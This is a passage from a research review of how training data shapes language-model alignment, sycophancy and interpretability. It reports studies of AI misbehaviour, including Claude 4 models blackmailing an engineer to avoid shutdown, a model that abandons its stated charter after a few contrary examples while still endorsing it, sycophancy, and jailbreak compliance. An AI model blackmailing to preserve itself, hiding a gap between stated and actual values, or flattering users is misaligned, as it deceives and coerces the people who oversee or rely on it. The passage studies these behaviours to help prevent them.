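Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The team also gave the questions to GPT-5.2, a far stronger model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore easily tell which option is aligned, and it could choose that option every time and still deceive someone in practice.

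A few of the answers are also debatable. In one scenario, an AI has information that would help solve a safety problem but can share it only through a channel it isn't authorized to use. The answer key labels sharing the information as aligned and staying within its role as misaligned, though many developers would prefer the opposite.

The close match between documents and questions is a more serious problem. The team generated each synthetic document from a test question and the action the AI was supposed to take. The team told the writing model not to repeat the options word for word, but thousands of documents about the same dilemma still come close to teaching the answer. The held-out questions are a better guide, and the good-example model did well on them. But a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both sets concern the standard worries of AI safety researchers.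 The results can't show whether good examples would make an assistant less likely to flatter a user about a poem.

On a separate personality test, training on the good examples lowered the base models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy. It barely changed broader traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences. The models may have learned from the documents how an AI should act in a crisis, but little about ordinary conversation.

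### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the closest thing to a replication, had less encouraging results. Researchers trained three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model: one on 340 million tokens of the good documents, one on the same amount of the bad ones, and one on neither. All three then had training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training.

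On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly. The good-document model did better on a blackmail scenario, while the bad-document model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

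With either set of documents, the model's chat scores were at least as high as with neither. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model and so help it learn good behaviour faster in later training. That fits the surprising success of the model trained on bad examples. But OpenAI added its documents late in training, the stage at which bad examples did lasting harm to the smaller models, so the two studies disagree on timing. OpenAI didn't test removing text about AI.

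Anthropic has had better results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers conclude that safety training had mostly covered chat rather than tasks in which the model uses tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the model was then drawing on its general idea of an AI.

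The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants it to have, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. This is better evidence of generalisation than the two-choice test provides, because the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's later training had no such aim, which may be one reason for the different results.

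Post-training still had a large effect. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misbehaviour on three scenarios of this kind fell from 22 percent to almost zero.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that later examples can just as easily undo the effect of earlier documents. They tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. In the main experiment, they trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in the test, the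 model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

Next, Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation. The task is artificial, and they ran most conditions only once. But a developer who relies on good documents in pretraining should worry about a few contrary examples in later training. Asking the finished model about its values may not reveal the problem.

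AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining for a model's alignment. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. That is a fair description of ordinary chat, but the blackmail results suggest that pretraining matters more in situations that post-training doesn't cover, so text about AI probably has the most influence there.

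### What a permissioned corpus leaves out

None of these experiments used a permissioned corpus, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. Talkie looks like an extreme case of the filtered model, since text from before 1931 doesn't discuss modern AI. But text from that period does include stories about hostile artificial beings, such as *Frankenstein* (1818) and *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot" and ends with robots wiping out nearly all of humanity.

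Talkie's base model may also have learned little about what "You are an AI" means, whereas the filtered model kept some basic knowledge of AI. On the personality test, the filtered base model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on undesirable traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. Talkie's understanding might be poorer still, with no settled expectation that an AI will behave well or badly. Its behaviour as an assistant would then depend even more on post-training.

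Comma's corpus must lack nearly all of the fiction about rogue AIs, because most modern novels and film scripts are under copyright. But it includes Wikipedia, which summarises the plots of many of these stories, and research papers make up a third of its main training mix. Some of those papers probably discuss deception and other misbehaviour by AI systems. The synthetic documents that changed the models' choices were often summaries and papers too, so losing the novels may not change much. Comma might have been trained on a larger share of text about AI than an ordinary model trained on web text. Running the blocklist over its published corpus would give a rough estimate of that share.

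Even if a permissioned corpus did lack text about AI, the evidence suggests that this would help much less than adding good examples. After post-training, filtering out text about AI had lowered misaligned choices by 6 percentage points, and adding good examples had lowered them by 24. Doing both lowered them by 26, so filtering added little to the effect of the good examples. The good examples had an advantage because they matched the test, but their lead over filtering was nearly as large on held-out questions, at 16 points compared with 18 on the matching ones.

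A licence rule is unlikely by itself to supply examples of AIs that face a hard choice and behave well, because people seldom write about them. The team tried making some by rewriting public-domain fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. They spend many words on plot and scenery and seldom involve the high-stakes dilemmas in the test. Anthropic's success with fiction suggests that stories can still help if they explain why the AI acts as it does.

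Adding good examples would cost little. Tice and colleagues reduced the final rate of misaligned choices to 9 percent with documents added only after midtraining, and generating a billion tokens of them cost about $500. At the same training speed, the extra stage would take a few dozen GPU-hours. Deciding who writes the documents is harder for a permissioned project, because commercial models generated many of the existing ones and the Common Pile's builders tried to keep model-generated text out. A permissioned project could pay people to write a smaller set, but nobody has shown how few documents would be enough.

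## Apertus and MixtureVitae: instruction data under licence limits, and sycophancy

Permitted text is harder to find for post-training than for pretraining. Hardly anyone writes instructions, assistant replies or preference judgements for their own purposes and releases them under an open licence, so most developers have other models write them. Nearly all of those models were trained on unlicensed web text, and some companies' terms restrict using their models' output to train competitors. The Common Pile's builders tried to exclude model-written text, while talkie's makers used Claude as a judge.

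Apertus and MixtureVitae were both published in September 2025. The Apertus project, which produced a Swiss model family, removed web text whose owners had opted out and checked the licences of its post-training data. The MixtureVitae project instead put model-written instructions into the pretraining corpus itself. Both projects checked the licence on a dataset, or on the model that wrote it, but neither excluded a model because of the text it had been trained on.

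### Apertus: web text without the opt-outs

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Most of the text came from web crawls such as FineWeb. The owners of the crawled pages never gave permission, and the team removed only the pages whose owners had refused it.

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers not to collect its pages. Developers who respect the file usually apply only the version from the day of the crawl, so a page collected in 2015 stays in a corpus even if its owner has since blocked AI companies. The Apertus team instead applied the rules of January 2025 to everything collected since 2013. They took the million English domains and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text, fetched every robots.txt file they could reach,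 and removed any content those files barred AI crawlers from collecting. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the non-English tokens.

The rule treated a missing opt-out as consent, so a site's text stayed in if the site had no such file or had gone offline. The file also reflects the wishes of whoever runs the site, who may not have written the text. Because so little was removed, the corpus is still much closer to an ordinary web corpus than to Comma's, and the opt-outs alone probably did not have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

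The team also removed the most toxic 5 percent of documents in nine languages. They trained their classifiers mainly on passages of old print that PleIAs had released with toxicity labels. Arnett and colleagues had shown that a classifier trained on web text judges old newspapers poorly. Here the mismatch was reversed, with classifiers trained mainly on old print judging web text. The team counted any passage with a score above zero as toxic. Most such scores were by far most often due to violence, so the classifiers may have learned to spot violence better than contempt. The team also didn't filter the English collections chosen for educational value, which supplied the general English text for the first third of the larger model's training.

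### What the licence filter cost

For post-training, the team kept only datasets whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use. They excluded data with share-alike or unclear licences and data from providers who had opted out of AI training. They also searched mixed collections for parts relicensed without the right to do so. These rules excluded StackExchange, an important part of Comma's training mix. The rules were not entirely consistent, because about 884,000 of the final 4.2 million examples are questions and answers from Wikipedia, whose articles carry a share-alike licence.

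Model-written text passed the check if its dataset had a suitable licence. The final mixture includes 299,000 WildChat conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT, and 447,000 examples from Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron data. The team filtered out names such as OpenAI and Anthropic so that Apertus would not copy other assistants' style or get confused about its own origin. This filter would not have caught a habit of flattering the user, which is harder to search for than a name.

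To measure the effect of the licence filter, the team also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint on the Tülu 3 data with and without the filter. Pretraining was the same in both cases, so this is direct evidence about a licence rule, though only at the post-training stage. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and ToxiGen here measures whether the model recognises toxic statements. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

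| Test | Without licence filter | With licence filter |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.8 | 39.1 |
| MMLU, strict scoring | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.6 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen | 64.2 | 59.8 |
| BBQ | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| IFEval | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| Average of all 13 scores | 46.6 | 43.5 |
| Average without the two MMLU scores | 45.5 | 45.6 |

The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report averages of 44.3 and 41.7, but those are the BBQ scores, probably listed there by mistake.

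MMLU accounts for the whole average loss, probably because the team excluded Flan v2, a large collection of academic tasks rewritten as instructions, from its preference data because of the licence. The team's version of MMLU uses a Flan-style prompt. The strict score also fell much further than the ordinary one, which suggests that the filtered model often had trouble putting its answer in the required form.

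The effects on alignment are small and mixed. The TruthfulQA score rose by 3 points, ToxiGen fell by 4 and BBQ fell by 3, while instruction-following barely changed. Each figure appears to come from a single run, and just removing benchmark questions from the training data had lowered the ToxiGen score by 2 points, so these changes may be partly noise.

### A charter and two judges

For preference training, the Apertus team used prompts from OLMo 2's preference data, leaving out Flan v2 and No Robots because of their licences. No Robots is a set of instructions and answers written by people. Apertus and five Llama and Qwen models then wrote replies to the remaining prompts. The licence rule therefore excluded human-written work while allowing output from models whose developers have not published their training text.

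Qwen3-32B sorted the prompts into 380,537 ordinary ones and 72,698 whose answers depend on a person's ideology. This method matched human labels 73 percent of the time, while pairs of human labellers agreed 66 percent of the time. The team scored replies to the ordinary prompts with a reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer. Other researchers had built this model from Llama 3.1 and 26 million preference pairs.

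For the controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B rated each reply from 1 to 9 on how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter, then compared the five best replies in pairs. The charter has 11 articles, based partly on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. One article calls for verified facts and sound reasoning. Another leaves final decisions to humans and rules out "any form of self-preservation or power-seeking". The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the articles, and an average of 97 percent of those who took a side agreed. Few people would object to principles this general, and the survey did not measure whether the model follows them.

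An algorithm called QRPO turns the judges' scores into training. Apertus first writes ten replies of its own to each prompt. The reward for any reply *y* is the share of those ten that score no higher than *y*:

R(y) = (number of the ten replies with a score ≤ the score of y) / 10

Training then moves the probability of the reply towards a target:

log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] = R(y)/β − log Z, where Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

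A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to its starting point. For a reply of average length, the team's setting works out at about 0.03. The target probability for a reply that beats all ten samples is then 33 times its old probability, compared with 1.2 times for a reply that beats nine and about 1/24 for one that beats eight. Training may stop well short of these targets, but they strongly favour the replies that the judge ranks at the very top. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to replies that agree with the user, those replies will take a disproportionate share of the top places.

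### Apertus against web-trained assistants

The table compares the smaller finished Apertus model with web-trained assistants of similar size. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, including ones that use known tricks to get around its safeguards, so lower scores are better. Higher scores are better on the other tests.

| Model | TruthfulQA | BBQ | ToxiGen | IFEval | HarmBench |
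|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 56.7 | 63.9 | 80.2 | 71.7 | 35.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.5 | 63.8 | 85.1 | 71.0 | 10.7 |
| Marin 8B | 55.2 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 73.6 | 84.7 | 78.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.4 | 72.9 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 16.2 |

Apertus falls within the range of the web-trained models on every test except TruthfulQA, where it leads by 0.2 points. These results show no sign that respecting opt-outs made the model easier or harder to align, but differences in the models' post-training could easily hide a small effect.

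Apertus probably scored poorly on HarmBench because its team did not try to make it resist jailbreaks during post-training. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, so the team left that job to separate filters. Without jailbreaks, Apertus complied with 16 percent of the harmful requests, Llama with 19 percent and OLMo 2 with 4 percent.

The team also measured toxic output on a tenth of RealToxicityPrompts, scoring it with Llama Guard instead of Perspective API. Anyone can download Llama Guard, so it will outlast the API. All five models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, too close to zero to tell them apart. Comparing base models would have been more informative, since post-training removes most of this behaviour.

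The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model scored 70.3 on ToxiGen, about 10 points below the smaller one, although both were trained on much the same text. A gap of that size between a permissioned model and a web-trained one could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the corpus.

### MixtureVitae: instructions inside the corpus

MixtureVitae is far smaller, at 211 billion tokens. Nguyen and colleagues argue that permitted human writing contains too little reasoning and dialogue, so they added a great deal of model-written text. They sort their sources into three tiers by legal risk:

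- Tier 1 has public-domain and openly licensed text.
- Tier 2 has source code from repositories that appear to carry permissive licences, although individual files in them may not.
- Tier 3 has government material, including about 11 billion tokens from outside the US federal government. For this, the builders rely on fair use and on European exceptions for text mining.

Each part of the corpus has a record of its origin, so a cautious developer can leave out the riskier tiers. But the first tier is less strict than its name suggests. The corpus includes YouTube Commons, which the Common Pile excluded because of licence laundering. Model-written text also qualifies for the first tier if the model has a permissive licence and its prompts came from permitted sources, but a developer can put such a licence on a model regardless of what it was trained on. The corpus also contains UltraFeedback,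 a preference dataset rated by GPT-4, a closed model, so the builders do not seem to have applied their rule everywhere.

The added text greatly improved performance in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of MixtureVitae scored 53 percent. Models trained on other corpora with the same recipe scored 2 to 6 percent. On MBPP, the programming test, the MixtureVitae model scored 38 percent, compared with 22 percent for Comma's corpus and 5 percent or less for the others. The gains remained after the researchers removed test questions that overlapped with the training text.

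The instruction data did not make the model better at following instructions. It scored 19 percent on IFEval, the same as a model trained on Comma's corpus and 1 point below one trained on C4, an ordinary web corpus. Nguyen and colleagues also trained models on 100 billion tokens with parts of the corpus removed. Without the instruction, reasoning and maths data, the GSM8K score fell from 47 to 3 percent, but the IFEval score rose from 14 to 19. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a 5-point rise could be chance. Still, these results give developers little reason to hope that training a base model on instructions will make it steerable.

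The team ran the same safety tests on models trained on MixtureVitae, Comma's corpus, Common Corpus and a filtered web corpus, and the MixtureVitae model had mixed results. It had the lowest rate of harmful replies on ToxiGen, 8.1 percent, and the highest on Do-Not-Answer, 28.2 percent. On AdvBench, its rate of 86.9 percent was about the same as the web corpus model's. Like Comma, the MixtureVitae model had not learned to refuse, and the results don't show any consistent benefit or harm from permissioned text.

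### Where sycophancy comes from

Model-written post-training data probably matters more for sycophancy than for toxicity, because flattery can be mistaken for helpfulness. Researchers have disagreed about where sycophancy starts. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models sided with the user more often, even before preference training, which suggested that learning to predict text was enough to produce the behaviour. If someone introduces themselves as a conservative, a model trained on many conversations may predict a conservative reply.

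The blogger nostalgebraist put similar questions to OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little sycophancy at any size. Sharma and colleagues then argued that preference data contributes to sycophancy, partly because people sometimes choose a well-written reply that agrees with the user over a correct one, and reward models trained on those choices sometimes score such replies higher too.

The 2026 measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that both sides were partly right. Even if a neutral score is as high as 50 percent, the base models already showed about half of the finished assistants' excess agreement with users, and post-training added the rest.

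Supervised fine-tuning accounted for the whole later rise in SmolLM3 and for between a third and two-thirds of it in the other two models, so preference training was not responsible for all of that rise either. An assistant can evidently learn sycophancy by imitating examples, before any preference training.

The disagreement about base models may arise because some were trained on more assistant replies than others. Developers now often add instruction data late in pretraining, as the Apertus team did in its last stage, so a recent base model may already have been trained on many such replies. OpenAI's older base models had probably been trained on far fewer. This is a guess, and the models differ in other ways. The tests matter too, because siding with a stranger's politics and giving up a fact may have different causes. The base models that Yao and colleagues studied mostly kept a factual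 answer when a user merely objected to it.

A permissioned corpus could therefore affect sycophancy in pretraining, but the later stages can add at least as much. In those stages, Apertus depended heavily on models trained on unlicensed text. Its charter calls for verified facts, which might discourage flattery, but the judge that applied the charter scored only the controversial prompts. For factual questions, where giving in to the user harms accuracy most, the team used an ordinary reward model, the kind that Sharma's team had found to favour agreement.

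Getting everyone's consent would not solve this. A new version of the model, released in July 2026, added support for images and audio (Swiss IT Magazine, *Apertus 1.5*), as well as reasoning and better instruction following (Swiss AI Initiative, *Apertus*). The privacy company Proton has since added Apertus to its assistant, Lumo, and users can choose to send the Apertus team anonymised feedback on its replies (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). Academic projects have rarely had such data, and the Apertus team has good reason to want it, because weaknesses on key tasks still limited the model after a year (Ibrahim, 2026, *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*).

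This feedback is about as well permissioned as preference data can be, but it may reward flattery, because people are rating replies to their own questions and opinions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, and said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The Apertus team should test for sycophancy before and after training on Lumo's ratings.

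### How to test permissioned text for sycophancy

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran more than 30 benchmarks on their finished models, but neither they nor Nguyen and colleagues measured sycophancy. A proper test would start with two matched models, one trained on openly licensed text and one on web text, with no instruction data in either. Nguyen's model without instruction data shows that the openly licensed one is practical to build at a small scale.

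Researchers would then post-train two versions of each twin. One would use only openly licensed examples and judgements from people, such as those in OpenAssistant. The other would use the usual model-written mixture, cut to the same size. Researchers would test all the models after every stage, both on opinions and on factual answers that a user disputes. The factual questions should have lettered options, which suit base models better than free conversation.

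If pretraining text matters, the twins should differ before post-training and stay apart afterwards. If post-training dominates, the four assistants should pair up by the data they received last, whichever corpus they started from. With 1,000 questions and agreement rates near 70 percent, the standard error of the difference between two models is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points. The test could therefore pick up a gap of 5 points but probably not one of 2. The researchers would also need several training runs per model, because chance differences between runs could be as large as the effect. To tell permission from subject matter, they could add a third model trained on web text with the same mix of subjects and dates as the permissioned corpus.

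A much cheaper experiment could come first. The Apertus team has published its checkpoints, post-training data and code, so other researchers could fine-tune one checkpoint with and without the licence filter, as the team did, and test both versions for sycophancy. This would show whether filtering post-training data by licence makes an assistant more or less sycophantic, but it would not measure the effect of pretraining text.

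## Olmo and its open training data: what a known corpus gives interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does. With only the finished weights, they can sometimes locate a behaviour in the network, but they can't tell which text it came from. To do that, they need the training text, which Ai2 publishes for its Olmo models (earlier spelled OLMo).

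In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They released every intermediate checkpoint, the post-training data, the pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens and the larger pool they drew it from. *SwaFlow* (2026) lists the mix's own weights as 76 percent Common Crawl, 14 percent academic PDFs and 0.04 percent Wikipedia. The corpus is documented but not permissioned, so studies of Olmo provide evidence about documentation but not about licences.

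### Matching output to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that highlights the passages in an Olmo model's reply that occur word for word in the model's training text, and lets the user open the documents that contain them. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

The search is this fast because Ai2 lists every position in the corpus in advance and sorts the list by the text that starts there, which puts passages with the same opening side by side. A program can then find the longest match for a phrase by repeatedly halving the list. The index has 12 parts, and searching each one takes about 40 steps of 2 disk reads, for a total of 960 reads per token of the reply. At 80,000 reads per second, searching for matches to a 100-token reply takes 1.2 seconds.

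Most matches are dull stock phrases, so the tool ranks each matching passage by

P(passage) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

where p(t) is the share of all training tokens that are token *t*. Long passages with unusual words get the lowest values. The tool keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the reply, starting with the lowest values, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping passages and sorts the documents by how well their words match the conversation. GPT-4o judged 63 percent of the top-ranked documents relevant.

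In one example, Olmo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found web pages with the same words. In another, Olmo solved a competition maths problem, and one line of its arithmetic also appeared in the post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching page didn't necessarily cause the model's output. Olmo might have learned about the Space Needle from many other pages that word the fact differently, and it might have written the same sentence without the matching page. OLMoTrace can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that on code with renamed variables, it did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each renamed variable breaks the match. Verbatim search is probably even less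 useful for tracing sycophancy, since a model can flatter people in words nobody has written before.

### Linking behaviour to a stage of training

Published checkpoints let researchers see when a behaviour appears, and a published corpus lets them look up what the model was training on at the time. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open training histories. In each trial, a user describes an action, such as baking peanut cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, so every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The score is

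capitulation = P(change of verdict | opposite opinion) − P(change of verdict | neutral remark)

averaged over both possible first verdicts. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just as midtraining introduced instruction data. This supports the guess that recent base models pick up some of their sycophancy from assistant-style text. The timing doesn't prove it, because midtraining also brought in new mathematics and code.

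In Apertus, by contrast, capitulation stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27, even though the pretraining text also included instruction-style sources. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.30, compared with 0.54 for the Olmo 3 base model. Apertus respected opt-outs, but this may not explain the gap, because it removed little text and the two models differ in almost everything else.

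### Estimating which documents mattered

The direct way to find out whether a document caused a behaviour is to delete it, retrain the model and look for a change. Nobody can do that for billions of documents. Influence functions, a common method of data attribution, estimate the result without retraining:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here *z* is a training document, *q* is an example of the behaviour, and L is the model's loss on each. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the current weights. Roughly, a document scores high if training on it would move the weights in the same direction as training on the behaviour. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely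 has.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores pick out the right text. They took samples of up to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, PleIAs' permissioned collection, and separated out the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction, such as reflexives ("himself"). They trained one model with those sentences and one without, to confirm that the ability to handle the construction came from them. Then they looked at which sentences scored highest, and ran a similar test with facts. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or the fact. The paper also cites earlier studies in which keyword search beat influence scores at finding documents that state a fact.

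Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech applied the method to Olmo 3, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*. They scored 5.68 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion documents, less than half a percent, sampled from 576 categories. The model's answers on SocialIQA, the test about people's motives and reactions, depended unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. When the researchers made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the document scores alone.

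This may help explain why Comma scored slightly above Llama on SocialIQA despite training on few personal blogs and little modern fiction. Forums make up a fifth of its main training mix, and their question-and-answer threads may have supplied some of what more blogs and novels would have.

### IF-Guide and the toxicity direction

Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to make models less toxic. They first scored whole documents in a billion-token web corpus, removed the ones that contributed most to toxic output, and retrained the model. Removing up to 10 percent of the documents lowered toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Removing half lowered it by a third but made the model noticeably less fluent.

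Their method, IF-Guide, scores single tokens instead. It subtracts each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, so that words like "the", which help with both, drop out. It then selects at most 2 percent of the corpus, including the tokens next to the high-scoring ones, and changes the training objective:

loss = −Σ log p(harmless tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens)

The second sum makes the model lower the probability of the selected tokens. Loss masking, used in some of the medical experiments, only ignores them. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter model, and lower is better in every column. The two toxicity columns give the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic completion in 25 tries, as judged by two classifiers.

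| Treatment | Mostly explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 56.3 | 18.7 |
| Toxic documents removed | 35.7 | 41.0 | 18.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 43.3 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide greatly reduced toxicity, with some loss of fluency. The first column probably overstates the reduction, because Coalson and colleagues chose their toxic examples with the same classifier and from the same benchmark, though not from the same prompts. The reduction is smaller but still large when measured with the second classifier. Fluency fell much less when they instead applied the method by fine-tuning finished base models.

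Coalson and colleagues describe these models as having no toxic direction in their activations, and one of their tests is consistent with this. They took prompts where the untreated model wrote a toxic word and estimated the probability of such words at each layer. The average probability rose to 16 percent in the untreated model. The preference-trained model behaved almost identically until its last three layers and ended at 13 percent. The average never exceeded 0.4 percent in the IF-Guide model.

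A steering test makes IF-Guide weaker evidence than it first appears that a model can be polite without any internal concept of toxicity. The researchers computed the difference between average activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts, then added it to or subtracted it from the final layer's activations. Adding it made the untreated model more toxic and had no effect on the IF-Guide model. But subtracting it made the IF-Guide model produce toxic text for practically every prompt. The researchers conclude that this direction suppresses toxicity in the IF-Guide model. The model therefore has a direction related to toxicity, and anyone with the weights could reverse it.

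A small corpus helps here because researchers can score all of it instead of sampling half a percent. Scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours on one high-end GPU, using a model with 160 million parameters in place of the larger one. If scoring time grows in proportion to corpus size, MixtureVitae's 211 billion tokens would take about 1,600 hours and Olmo 3's 6 trillion about 45,000.

### How often a fact must occur

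Whether a smaller corpus also gives a model a cleaner internal structure is a different matter. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. Between reading "Miles Davis plays the" and producing "trumpet", a model does a long series of nonlinear calculations. For some relations, though, a single linear formula approximates the whole series:

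o ≈ βWs + b

Here *s* is the model's internal state for the subject (Miles Davis) and *o* is the state from which it produces the answer. The researchers estimate W and b from eight examples of the relation and choose the scaling factor β separately. To test the formula, they use it to edit the subject's state to make the model give a different answer, such as "guitar". They call a relation nearly perfectly linear if these edits succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

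They then counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training text. The more often they did, the better the edits worked, with a correlation of 0.82. Relations became nearly linear above these average counts:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

The thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so we can't infer from them how often a single fact must occur. They held at every checkpoint the team tested, which suggests the number of occurrences matters more than the stage of training. Larger models may need fewer occurrences, but three models are too few to be sure.

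A model can answer correctly without representing the underlying relation linearly. Given a few examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for a star 84 percent of the time, but edits that relied on a linear representation of the relation worked only 44 percent of the time. Testing only the model's answers would not have revealed this gap. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

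OLMo 7B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 co-occurrences is one for every 2 billion tokens. At the same density, Comma's 1-trillion-token run would contain 500, many of them repeats of the same documents. A model trained on a smaller corpus would therefore represent relations less linearly if density were constant, but density varies a lot between corpora. Wikis make up 10 percent of Comma's main mix, so Comma may well represent capitals and currencies as linearly as a web-trained model does. It is less likely to do so for everyday matters that people discuss mainly on personal blogs.

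Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for later work, so their study doesn't show that the figure of 1,000 applies to insults or flattery. Still, their result is consistent with the 4chan experiment, in which rare concepts seemed to overlap more with others. Neither study suggests that leaving material out of a corpus makes the remaining concepts overlap less.

The counts also help with models whose training text is secret. The researchers trained a program on OLMo to predict how often a term had appeared in training from how linear its relations were, then tried it on GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65 percent of the answers, compared with 42 percent when it used only GPT-J's accuracy and answer probabilities. Some estimates were far off, such as 974,550 appearances for the constellation Boötes, which had appeared 2,817 times.

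### Small, simple corpora

The best-known case for simple text is TinyStories, a dataset Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li built in 2023 from short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote with words a small child would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories from it, and Eldan and Li found that individual neurons and attention heads often had clearer roles than those in larger models. But these models were also tiny, and a network with few neurons is easier to inspect whatever text it was trained on. Permissioned corpora also have little in common with these stories, since they are full of patents, statutes and research papers.

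It is unclear how much findings from small models apply to larger ones. Benchmark scores are fairly predictable. In Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, a trend line through four open models with 275 million to 1.4 billion parameters predicted the average score of a 2.7-billion-parameter model to within 0.3 points. Even the smallest of these models had a large training corpus, of more than 400 billion tokens. In the IF-Guide experiments, a 160-million-parameter model selected toxic tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model about as well as the larger model did. Internal structure seems less predictable, since the number of co-occurrences a relation needed differed fourfold between the two OLMo models. A researcher could reasonably use a small model to find suspicious documents, but should check any claim about internal concepts on the larger model.

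### Tracing and predicting misalignment

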